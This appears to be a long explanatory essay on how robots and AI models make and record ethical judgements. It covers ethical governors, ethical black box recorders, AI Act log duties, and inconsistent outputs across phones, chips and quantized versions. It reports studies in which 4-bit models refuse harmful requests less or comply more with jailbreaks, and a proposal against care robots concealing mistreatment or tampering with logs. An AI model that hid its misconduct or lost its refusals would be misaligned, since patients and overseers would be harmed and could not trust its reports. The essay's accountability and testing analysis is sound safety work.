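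| Could a camera see the woman? | Yes, if the images include the left-side camera |
| Why did the software register a side collision? | Only if the sensor information includes the position it had assigned to her |
| Why did it reject the place where it had stopped? | Only if the record includes the map's label for the lane |
| Why did a side collision lead to pulling over? | No, because the answer is in the design documents |

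The recorder would therefore have shown the dragging to any official who read its data, far more reliably than a video call with a bad connection. It would have revealed much less about why the car acted as it did. The safety case should help here, since it ought to explain how the car responds to each kind of collision. An investigator could then compare the rule with what the car did, but she might still not know how the software had interpreted the situation.

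Makers could record that step for the main choices. For the San Francisco crash, three extra entries would have explained much of what the car decided: the type of collision the software registered, the position it assigned to the woman, and the response it selected. Such entries reveal little about a bystander's identity and take up far less space than video. They would be harder to standardise, because another maker's software may not sort collisions into types, and a system trained as one large network may have no such intermediate result to store.

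Exponent inspected the car, used Cruise's own software to display the logs, read the engineering documents, and met Cruise's engineers many times. Before publishing the analysis, Cruise blacked out confidential parts, including much of how the software graded a collision and where it was allowed to pull over. Outsiders can read about the mistakes the software made that night but can't check the whole rule it was following.

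## Robots that judge their own actions, and the recorder proposed for them

Exponent had to read Cruise's engineering documents to find the rule that the car followed after the collision. Some robotics researchers want to put a robot's moral rules in a separate component that checks each action before the robot takes it. Others want every robot to carry a recorder that stores its decisions and the reasons for them. The two ideas work well together because the recorder can log the exact rule that stopped an action.

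### An armed robot with a veto

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech called the checking component an ethical governor. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype meant to keep an armed robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its forces may fire).

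Suppose a drone's planning software proposes a missile strike on an army truck parked beside a hospital. The governor intercepts the command because it involves lethal force. It gathers evidence about the scene and turns it into logical statements, such as "the target is an army truck" and "a hospital is within 50 metres". It then compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on strikes this close to a hospital, and obligations. The governor vetoes any action that breaks even one prohibition or fails to fulfil even one obligation.

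According to Arkin and colleagues, the governor must notify the planning software, so it can look for another plan, and warn the human operator which constraints the strike might have broken. If the planner then proposes waiting until the truck is on an open road, and this breaks no constraint, the governor estimates collateral damage. It searches for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the truck with the least harm to anyone else.

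Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that a message would also go to military lawyers for review afterward, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. The robot would therefore make the judgement, and a central authority would review some of the results. Arkin didn't know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the design.

The tests of the governor left out the hardest part, which is identifying targets. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that Arkin's team openly assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle and state how uncertain it was. The case studies supplied this information as part of the scenario, so they could show that the governor applied its rules correctly to the facts it received, but not that a drone can tell an army truck from an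 ambulance. If the drone mistook an ambulance for an army truck, the governor would approve the strike without breaking any of its rules.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that he wanted a design that would also work outside the military, and that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. It monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. Many people with Parkinson's lose control of their facial muscles, so a patient who is grateful or in pain may look indifferent. Caregivers can misread this and may then give worse care.

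When a caregiver loses patience and raises his voice, one part of the governor detects this and turns it into a logical statement. A second part applies rules to that statement and selects a response, such as a spoken comment or a gesture. The military governor blocks actions that the robot has planned, whereas this one has the robot step in only when a rule calls for it. The robot also has more time to compute than one that must prevent a collision.

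This version also assumes that perceptual cues mean what the rules take them to mean. A caregiver may speak loudly because the patient is hard of hearing, and the robot would then interrupt a harmless conversation. A quietly contemptuous caregiver might never trigger it. Dennis and Fisher write that the case studies for all the systems they surveyed, including both governors, either interpreted the scene in very simple ways or used an "oracle", a stand-in that supplies the facts in the right form. The tests of both governors are therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a real quarrel in a noisy kitchen.

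Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* why this problem is hard to eliminate through engineering. Sensors produce continuous values, such as loudness, but logical rules need statements that are true or false, so someone has to choose the loudness at which a voice counts as raised. Like the cut-off in a phone's nudity filter, that number is part of the ethical rule, even though it is in the perception software, where people are unlikely to look for a moral choice.

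Mathematical proof doesn't help much with this either. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to prove that ETHAN chooses a plan that violates an ethical principle only if every other available plan is worse. But ETHAN received its plans already labelled with the principles each would violate, and the proof does not cover mislabelled plans.

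### What the ethical black box stores

If these robots are most likely to go wrong in what they perceive, an investigator needs to know what the robot perceived as well as what it decided. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed giving every robot the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield said the law should require a standard device that continuously logs the time along with the robot's internal state, its key decisions and samples of its sensor data. He and his colleagues later said they call the recorder "ethical" because it would be unethical not to have one.

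Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented the draft open standard, a first version for comment, covering robots that interact with people. Under the standard, data may flow from the robot to the recorder but never back, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

The recorder holds three kinds of record, all in plain text with a date and time:

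- One record identifies the robot, its maker and the recorder, and gives the contact details of a responsible person.
- One record gives the number of entries in the log and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- All the other records describe what the robot did. They can include motor positions, sensor readings, battery level, sound, camera pictures, commands from the user, and a numeric code for each decision with a reason in words.

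Each robot maker decides what the codes in its robots' logs mean. Winfield's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021) gives the example of a small wheeled robot that logs a code for "turn left", an angle of 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right".

The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera picture every ten seconds, and commands whenever someone gives them. It doesn't set a retention period. The recorder overwrites the oldest entries when its memory is full, so a larger memory keeps a longer record. The draft's example allows 307,200 bytes for a picture, and storing it as text doubles that. At one picture every ten seconds, pictures would take up about 5.3 gigabytes a day, and a 32-gigabyte card would hold about six days of them.

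The draft has no rule on who may read the log and does little to stop anyone from changing it. Each record ends with a non-cryptographic checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents. This catches accidental damage, but someone who deliberately alters a record can compute a new checksum to match. The draft is also inconsistent, since it calls for a 64-bit checksum but leaves room for only 32 bits.

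### A refusal, and how to explain it

Suppose Edith asks her care robot to bring her the box on the kitchen table, and it refuses. The robot has a rule against fetching medicine before the next dose is due. Her daughter complains, and an investigator opens the log and compares the reason for the refusal with the camera picture.

| What the picture shows | Logged reason | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
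| A box of tissues | Medicine, next dose at 18:00 | Perception error: the robot took tissues for medicine |
| Painkillers that Edith may take whenever she needs them | Medicine, next dose at 18:00 | Faulty rule: it ignores medicine without fixed times |
| A box of tissues | Object not on the approved list | Faulty rule: it blocks harmless things that nobody listed |
| Heart pills, due at 18:00 | Medicine, next dose at 18:00 | No error |

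The logged reason is the same in three of the four cases, so without the picture, engineers couldn't tell from the log whether the robot had made a perception error, followed a faulty rule, or correctly refused. They can fix the first case by improving the recognition software, but not the second, because the robot recognised the painkillers correctly.

The investigator could confirm a perception error by running the picture through the same version of the recognition software. But she might not have the picture or the robot's version number, because the draft standard makes both optional, along with the decision code and the reason. A recorder could comply while storing little more than times and checksums. Even if it stores pictures, the nearest one may be several seconds old and show the hallway. Charisi and colleagues also wanted the recorder to log the internal states of an ethical governor.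 For Edith's robot, these would include what it identified the object as and the constraint that blocked the action, and I think a standard should make both compulsory.

### Trials of the recorder

Winfield and Jirotka developed the recorder in RoboTIPS, a British research project that ran from March 2019 to February 2024, according to its *Project information*. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022) reports that the team built and tested recorders for two robots, the e-puck and MIRO. In April 2022 the team rehearsed an accident in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, played a care robot.

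The project had already worked through a fictional case on paper in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). An elderly woman named Rose climbs on a chair, falls, and lies on the floor until a neighbour finds her. Her care robot should have raised the alarm, but its log of the previous 24 hours has no entry for the fall. The log records that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors around her home, and that its own sensors were producing bad data. The investigators conclude that a cleaner had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors by regularly wiping it with disinfectant. The robot had asked for help with the connection several times, but only by speaking aloud to Rose, who probably didn't understand the problem.

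The case is a good example of using a log to explain why a robot failed to do something. But the researchers invented both the accident and the log, so the case can't show that a real log would be this clear.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a better test, a mock accident staged in Bristol in February 2024. Volunteers played warehouse staff, and one of them, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton for lifting heavy loads. He quarrelled with a colleague, "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went back to lifting boxes without a supervisor, and a box appeared to hit him in the face. The organisers had cut the exoskeleton's power as part of the scenario. Two investigators who hadn't watched the events interviewed everyone and read the log, which contained 12 readings per second.

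The investigators couldn't establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which counted in Paul's favour, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of it. They were much more confident about the second accident, because every reading dropped to zero when Paul fell. Winfield and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but a log full of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. For that reason, they also recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working.

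The investigators found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool that could plot it or play it back. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. However, they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

No second team investigated without the log, so we can't say how much the log improved the findings. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also helped write *Robot Accident Investigation*, so he already knew the method well. The exoskeleton made no moral judgement during the trial. The trial supports using the recorder to reconstruct a mechanical failure, but it didn't test whether investigators can use a log to tell a perception error from a faulty rule.

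All these recorders came out of the research project, and none of the trials involved a care robot that someone had bought and was using at home. Part of the reason may be that such robots are still rare. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) reviewed 93 systems for remote care. Sixteen had a robot body, and none of those had reached sustained everyday use. For 24 of the 93 systems, the published papers either described no human oversight, audit trail or similar safeguard, or gave too little detail to tell. The review treats ElliQ, a companion robot for older people that is already on sale, as a borderline case because it offers reminders and conversation but leaves medical decisions to others.

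### Recording people at home

Edith's robot may record her getting dressed, arguing with her son or talking to her doctor on the phone. It also records visitors who never agreed to be recorded, and a person with dementia may not remember that it is recording. Charisi and colleagues left it to future research to decide what data a recorder should store, how often, over what period and with what privacy protection. The 2022 draft began to address what data to store and how often.

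The simplest remedy is to keep data for a limited time, which overwriting does automatically. But if Edith's daughter complains after two weeks, a six-day log will no longer include the refusal. The robot could save a copy whenever something goes wrong, as a car's recorder does after a collision, but Rose's robot didn't notice her fall, so it wouldn't have known to save one.

Another remedy is to keep the log locked until there has been an incident, but someone then has to decide what counts as one. A fall is an obvious case. *Robot Accident Investigation* predicts that care robots will also cause psychological harm, for example when a user comes to believe that the robot cares for her, and such harm has no clear moment at which to unlock the log. Locking the log would also rule out some of the uses Winfield and colleagues recommend. They want designers to use it to find bugs, and users to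 be able to ask a robot why it just did something. Both uses require someone, or the robot, to read the log when there has been no incident.

A third proposal deals with tampering. Cooney, Pashami and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots*, worry that a future robot might mistreat a patient and then conceal it. They propose that care robots report to a blockchain, a record held by many parties so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. Independent systems, such as sensors in the home, would occasionally check on the robot, and the authorities could ban algorithms that might cause harm or allow dishonesty. They also suggest that if a robot could care about its own survival, its software could be deleted when its patient dies, giving it a reason to look after the patient.

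Cooney and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their scheme. Summaries would keep the shared reports short but might leave out important events, and the scheme fails if the robot, the home's sensors and the caregivers all collude. A shared record also preserves false reports without correcting them. Spreading copies of a patient's care history among many parties is a poor way to protect her privacy, especially if nobody can delete them later.

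A hash chain would avoid some of this. The robot computes a cryptographic fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is a function that gives a completely different result if anything in its input changes. The robot sends only the latest fingerprint to an outside body once a day, and the entries stay in Edith's home. If someone later alters Tuesday's refusal, the fingerprints from that entry onward change and no longer match those the outside body received. The robot can still delete old entries, as long as it keeps the fingerprint where the remaining log begins. This method detects later changes to the log, but not entries that were wrong when the robot recorded them.

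### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. Ragusa and colleagues note that whether a care system is high-risk depends on its intended use, the type of product and the setting. A care robot would most likely qualify as a medical device that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems, so it wouldn't cover Arkin's drone.

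Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 separately requires the provider, usually the maker, to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The Act leaves open what control means when, for example, a maker could retrieve a log remotely but never does.

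Someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes doesn't count as a deployer, which matters a great deal when a log exists only on a customer's device.

| Arrangement | Who must keep the log? |
|---|---|
| The robot sends its log to the maker | The maker |
| A care agency places the robot in Edith's home and can download the log | The agency |
| Edith buys the robot herself, and only she can reach the log | Probably nobody |

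In the last case the robot must be able to produce a log, but it could overwrite it after six days without anyone breaking these rules. The design that best protects Edith's privacy therefore also frees the maker from the duty to keep records. I don't think Edith should be responsible for storing six months of pictures of her kitchen, but the law could require the robot to store the text entries for that long. At 300 characters every two seconds, they would take up about 2.4 gigabytes. Keeping one picture with each refusal would add about 2.2 gigabytes if the robot refused 20 times a day. An investigator could then explain most refusals, but not the times when the robot wrongly agreed to do something.

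Article 72 of the Act also requires providers to systematically collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. But Edith has no duty to send the maker anything. If her log never leaves the robot, the maker will learn about wrong refusals mainly from complaints, and it can't report incidents it doesn't know about.

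None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A care robot that qualifies as a medical device would fall under the later date.

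## One model on many devices: experiments on inconsistent behaviour

To find out why a care robot refused an order, an investigator may run the robot's last picture through the same model on another machine. She must then assume that the model gives the same output on both machines. In an early study, *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) measured how well such assumptions hold for phones. They photographed the same pictures with five phones, and the same image-recognition model often recognised the object in one phone's photo but not in another's.

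### Five phones in front of a screen

The phones were an iPhone XR, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and models from LG, HTC and Motorola. The researchers fixed them to a mount facing a computer screen, in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone photographed every picture. Repeating this from five angles produced 68,125 photos. The researchers ran MobileNetV2, a small network suited to phones, on all the photos and checked its answers by hand. They used the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) throughout.

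Cidon and colleagues call a prediction unstable if the model is right for at least one phone's photo of a picture and clearly wrong for another's. They ignore pictures the model got wrong for every phone, because it is hard to say which wrong answer is worse. By this definition, 14–17% of the pictures had unstable predictions.

Some of this inconsistency comes from ordinary camera noise. The Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the model labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". But labels differed much less often between photos from the same phone model than between photos from different ones. The 14–17% figure also depends on the number of phones, since each extra phone adds another chance for labels to differ. Labels from any two of the five phones would typically differ less often than that.

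### Why accuracy hides the problem

The model's accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone's photos, but similar accuracy does not show that the phones behaved alike.

Suppose two phones run a nudity filter, and each is right about 80% of the pictures. Let x be the share that both get right. Each phone is then right on a further 0.8 − x that the other gets wrong, so the share on which they differ is:

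d = 2(0.8 − x)

If two phones each classify 80% of pictures correctly, how often they differ depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both are right on 80% of the pictures and they never differ. If they never get the same picture wrong, both are right on 60% and they differ on 40%. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and they differ on 32%. With five such phones, every picture could be unstable, meaning that some phones get it right and others get it wrong, because each phone could fail on a different fifth of the pictures.

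A filter either blurs a picture or shows it, so two phones give different results whenever only one of them is correct. If two sisters' phones each misclassify a different 200 of 1,000 pictures, they will give different results for 400 of them, even though the maker can truthfully report 80% accuracy for both.

Neither sister is worse off on average, and phones that always agreed would share every mistake, like driverless cars running the same software. But when phones disagree, a child's protection depends on which phone she was given. Nobody chose this difference, whereas an owner might choose a car's ethics setting. Disagreement also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a parent who reports a missed picture may hear that the maker can't reproduce the problem on its own phone.

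### What made the phones disagree

Cidon and colleagues then varied one thing at a time.

| What varied | Accuracy | Unstable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (three levels) | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image processing (two programs) | 49.96% and 54.75% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system (five phones) | Not reported | 0.64% |

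A phone's image processing turns raw sensor data into a picture, for example by correcting colours and removing noise. The researchers could not fully access this step on any phone, so they used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins. The 14.11% therefore shows how much image processing can matter, but does not measure its effect between these phones.

For the last row, the team loaded the same stored photos onto five other phones. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave matching results, which differed slightly from those of the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The operating systems apparently decoded JPEG files differently, because the discrepancies disappeared when the team used PNG files instead. The team detected no differences caused by the processors.

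### The same input on different chips

Nobody seems to have repeated the camera experiment on newer phones. Later researchers have mostly given different machines an identical input, as in the processor test, and several found differences.

When the same model gives different outputs on different devices, the usual cause is rounding. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) explains that a computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders. *MLVC* (2026), a project on video compression, ran a very simple network on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices, and no two graphics or AI chips produced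 identical outputs.

Differences in a model's raw outputs between devices are harmless unless they push a score across a cut-off. *CLAID* (2023) describes a cough detector that processed the same recordings on Android and iOS. For one six-second recording, 219 of 400 raw outputs differed between the two systems, but both counted the same number of coughs across the test. In *Heirloom* (2026), language models gave the same top label on phones as on a graphics processor for 2,234 of 2,260 inputs, or 98.8%.

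*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (November 2026) reports running the same model files on a Mac and on a small computer board for drones. The overall scores were close, but the machines chose different answers to some questions. The researchers reran 20 of those questions per model three times on each machine, and every disagreement recurred. An investigator who replayed a drone's decision on a Mac could therefore get the same misleading answer every time.

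The software that runs a model can matter more than the chip. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared six such programs on one type of server chip, using a school mathematics test. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B scored between 73.3% and 84.8%, depending on the program. Almost all of that gap came from one program, Ollama, since the other five were within 1.2 points of each other.

Moving the judgement to a server doesn't guarantee consistency either. A server often processes several requests together, and the grouping can affect how the model's calculations are rounded. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) found that a model's label changed on 5 of 70 prompts for this reason. When the researchers switched on a mode that removes the effect of grouping, all 350 outputs matched those from processing the prompts one at a time.

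### Quantization

These comparisons used the same model on every machine. But a phone has less memory than a server, so in practice it may run a smaller version of the model than the one its maker tested. Quantization makes such a version by storing the weights with fewer bits. A model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A common 4-bit format uses about 4.5 bits per weight, including scaling information, which reduces the size to about 1.7 gigabytes.

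In a simple version of the method, software divides the weights into groups of 64 and replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With 4 bits there are 16 values, so if the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart and rounding moves a weight by at most 0.025. With 8 bits the largest error is about 0.0015, and with 3 bits it is about 0.054. Billions of these small errors together can change what a model does.

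### New biases at 3 and 4 bits

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, choosing only those where the correct answer is that the information given isn't enough to tell. One might mention an old and a young colleague and ask which of them is forgetful.

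Each version answered every question five times. The researchers selected the questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotypical answer, then counted how many of them received at least one stereotypical answer after quantization.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
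| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

The average scores that Rath and Maliakkal report imply that at 3 bits the newly biased questions drew the stereotypical answer about nine times in ten, well above the threshold of one in five.

Questions that start without any bias can only stay the same or get worse, so even harmless random changes would produce some new biases. The 8-bit results give a rough estimate of how many, and the 3-bit results show far more. Overall, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Some questions improved, since those that had always drawn the stereotypical answer did so less often at 3 bits. Severe rounding apparently disrupts whatever the model has learned, and these models had mostly learned to answer "unknown".

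The paper also claims that standard quality checks miss these changes. It bases this on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The abstract says perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits, but the paper's results show rises of 2.8% to 10.5%. At 3 bits, Phi's perplexity rose by 83%, which any competent tester would notice. The evidence for the claim is stronger for Mistral at 4 bits, where perplexity rose by only 2.8% while 5.6% of the unbiased questions became biased.

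### Quality scores and refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether developers can skip safety tests if a compressed model still writes well. He compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models with at most about 7 billion weights. For each combination, he measured text quality and, separately, how often the model refused harmful requests, answered truthfully and avoided bias.

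He called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10. Nine of the 51 combinations met this definition, and another came close. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. In the worst case, a small Llama model's refusal rate fell by 68 points after GPTQ, while its main quality score rose by 8 points.

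Compression shouldn't make a model 8 points better, so the quality score may be crude. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on how refusals are counted. When a language model judged the replies, the refusal rates of the GPTQ versions changed by at most 51 points, which is still a very large change. All ten combinations kept their classification when Kadadekar had a second language model judge the replies, but no human checked the labels.

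The use of 4 bits can't be the whole explanation, because Q4_K_M, another format that uses roughly 4 bits, changed the judged refusal rate by at most 3 points in each of the six models.

### Rounding errors against random changes

If quantization changes a model's refusals, any other change of the same size to its weights might too. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya tested this in November 2026 on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

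Kaya first looked for shifts in behaviour at 4 bits and found two. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original model when someone had already written the start of a compliant reply. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

Kaya then built versions of the two models that had shifted, with their rounding errors altered. Some versions had the same errors shuffled among nearby weights, and others had random noise of the same size instead. One version of each model had every error reversed, so a weight that rounding had raised by 0.01 was lowered by 0.01. The table shows the change in the share of compliant or harmful replies, in percentage points.

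| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already started | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The average effect of the random versions was close to zero. The real errors moved each model in a definite direction, and the reversed errors seemed to move it the other way. Neither reversed result is statistically significant by itself, but both differ clearly from the real 4-bit result. Kaya concludes that the direction depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors. This seems right for these two models, although there were only six random versions, and individual ones moved Llama by as much as 7 points.

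Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The usual quality check would not have caught the change, because a version with only half the rounding error predicted text almost exactly as well as the original but complied 5.8 points less often.

A net shift can also hide how many individual answers changed. Of the 562 requests in the Qwen test, the answers to 68 went from harmless to harmful at 4 bits, and the answers to 33 went the other way. That is a net shift of 35 requests (6.2 percentage points), but 101 answers (18%) changed category. Even the 8-bit version changed the verdict on 9.6% of requests, with almost no net effect. Kaya reasonably treats these changes as noise, because the question was whether quantization makes a model more or less compliant, but they are the main result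 for someone who wants every phone in a fleet to respond alike.

### Models that keep refusing

Other studies found that quantization barely affects refusals. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) gave six models 313 forbidden requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Compared with the 16-bit versions, the share of harmful replies changed by at most 3 percentage points and the share of refusals by at most 4. At 4 bits, internal measurements suggested that the smallest model had become slightly worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, but its replies were no more harmful.

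*UniComp* (2026) comes closest to testing moral judgement. On ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% at full precision and 65.9% after either AWQ or GPTQ. Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, lowered the score more, to 54.6% in one version.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) offers an explanation. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction, a particular pattern of numbers in its internal activity. In two Llama models, quantization left this direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. After pruning, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90.

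This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chhabra and Khalili don't report how often the quantized models refused. Kadadekar measured the same similarity in his AWQ and GPTQ versions. It was above 0.97 in all of them, including those that had largely stopped refusing, so a model can apparently keep the direction without refusing.

### Why the results differ

Kaya's experiment explains much of the disagreement. AWQ produced the same shift as standard 4-bit rounding in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M produced no shift in either model. Two researchers testing "a 4-bit Llama" may have copies with different rounding errors, so they can get different results without either making a mistake.

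A test of borderline requests will also find more changes than a test of blatant ones. A model that firmly refuses a request will probably still refuse it after its weights change slightly, but it may answer one that it had only just refused. Cidon and colleagues saw something similar with photos, where the model was usually unsure about the unstable ones. Kaya's Llama model shifted on jailbreak prompts when it wrote the start of the reply itself, but not on the same prompts when a compliant opening was already written.

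Researchers also count refusals differently. Prosvirnin and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases at the start of each reply. One of their models, which its developers had trained to offer safe alternatives, scored zero refusals because it always began by explaining that the request was illegal.

Finally, *Silent Alarm* and *UniComp* report overall rates, which can stay the same even when individual answers differ, as with the two phones that are each right 80% of the time. The studies are good evidence that reducing a model to 4 bits needn't make it more dangerous on average, but they don't show that a phone running the 4-bit version would refuse the same requests as a server running the 16-bit version.

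### From the laboratory to devices in use

None of these experiments observed a device making a moral decision while someone was using it. Cidon and colleagues used photos of bottles and bags, which are easier to obtain lawfully than the images a nudity filter has to recognise. The language-model studies used public models and benchmark questions. Kaya points out that the study doesn't cover phone makers' own methods, which may train a model to cope with rounding. Apple's or Google's models could be either more or less stable than the ones tested.

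The experiments also don't measure how often people meet a borderline case. Suppose a child receives 1,000 pictures a year, 1 in 200 is borderline, and two phone models disagree about 15% of the borderline ones. The models would then disagree about 0.75 of that child's pictures a year, which her parents would probably never notice. For 10 million children, they would disagree about 7.5 million pictures a year. A maker would need to replace these invented numbers with data from ordinary use.

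### Training a model to be stable

Cidon and colleagues tried to reduce instability by retraining the model with a new penalty:

L = L₀ + αLₛ

L₀ is the usual penalty for wrong answers. Lₛ is a penalty for responding differently to two versions of the same picture, such as a Samsung photo and an iPhone photo. α sets how much Lₛ counts.

The paper reports that the method reduced instability by up to about 75%, but it doesn't make the baseline clear. In the best result, 3.91% of pictures were unstable between the Samsung and the iPhone. That is a quarter of 15.6%, so the 75% probably compares the retrained model with the original. Ordinary retraining on Samsung photos, without the new penalty, already reduced instability to 7.22%, so the penalty itself cut the remaining instability by about 46%, which is still useful.

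Photographing everything with every new phone would be impractical, but ten iPhone photos of each kind of object worked almost as well, at 4.22%. Artificial changes to colour, brightness and compression gave 4.52% without any new photos. The team tested these methods on only two phones, so it's uncertain how well they would work on the thousands of phone models in use. A stable AI model can also be consistently wrong, although accuracy rose slightly in these tests.

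Two simpler remedies were less useful. Only two of the five phones could supply raw images, and giving these to the model reduced instability by only 11.5%. Counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three reduced instability by about 30%, but this doesn't suit a filter, which has to either blur a picture or show it.

Stability training targets differences between photos. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) deals with differences between chips by keeping the order of additions the same. This made the results of a model's main calculations identical on three generations of Nvidia server chips. Phone makers would need something similar for chips from several competing companies.

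Rath and Maliakkal suggest simulating rounding errors while training a model to behave safely, or storing the weights that matter most for safety with more bits. They didn't test either idea.

### Testing each compressed version

Kadadekar wants developers to run safety tests alongside quality tests on every compressed model, not only when its quality looks suspicious. Kaya recommends giving each compressed model and its original the same requests, counting the changes in each direction, and comparing the net shift with that of an 8-bit version, where rounding does almost no harm. Rath and Maliakkal would also check individual questions for new biases and test whether the model still responds with "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

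Detecting a small shift takes many requests. With 400 jailbreak prompts, Kaya could place Llama's shift between −14.0 and −6.2 points. A test with 50 would probably miss a shift of a few points. A maker that supports three sizes of model, four formats and five chips has 60 combinations to test, and sending 500 requests to each produces 30,000 replies per update. A large company can manage that. But Kaya notes that third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command, and they may not test the copies at all.

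A quick screen could help decide what to test first. Kadadekar built one from changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous versions and rated 23 of the other 35 as low risk. But he designed it on the same data, and he warns that other developers would have to recalibrate it. A maker could also add a guard model to check the main model's answers, but the guard model would need the same tests if it were quantized too.

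### Replaying a fixed test set

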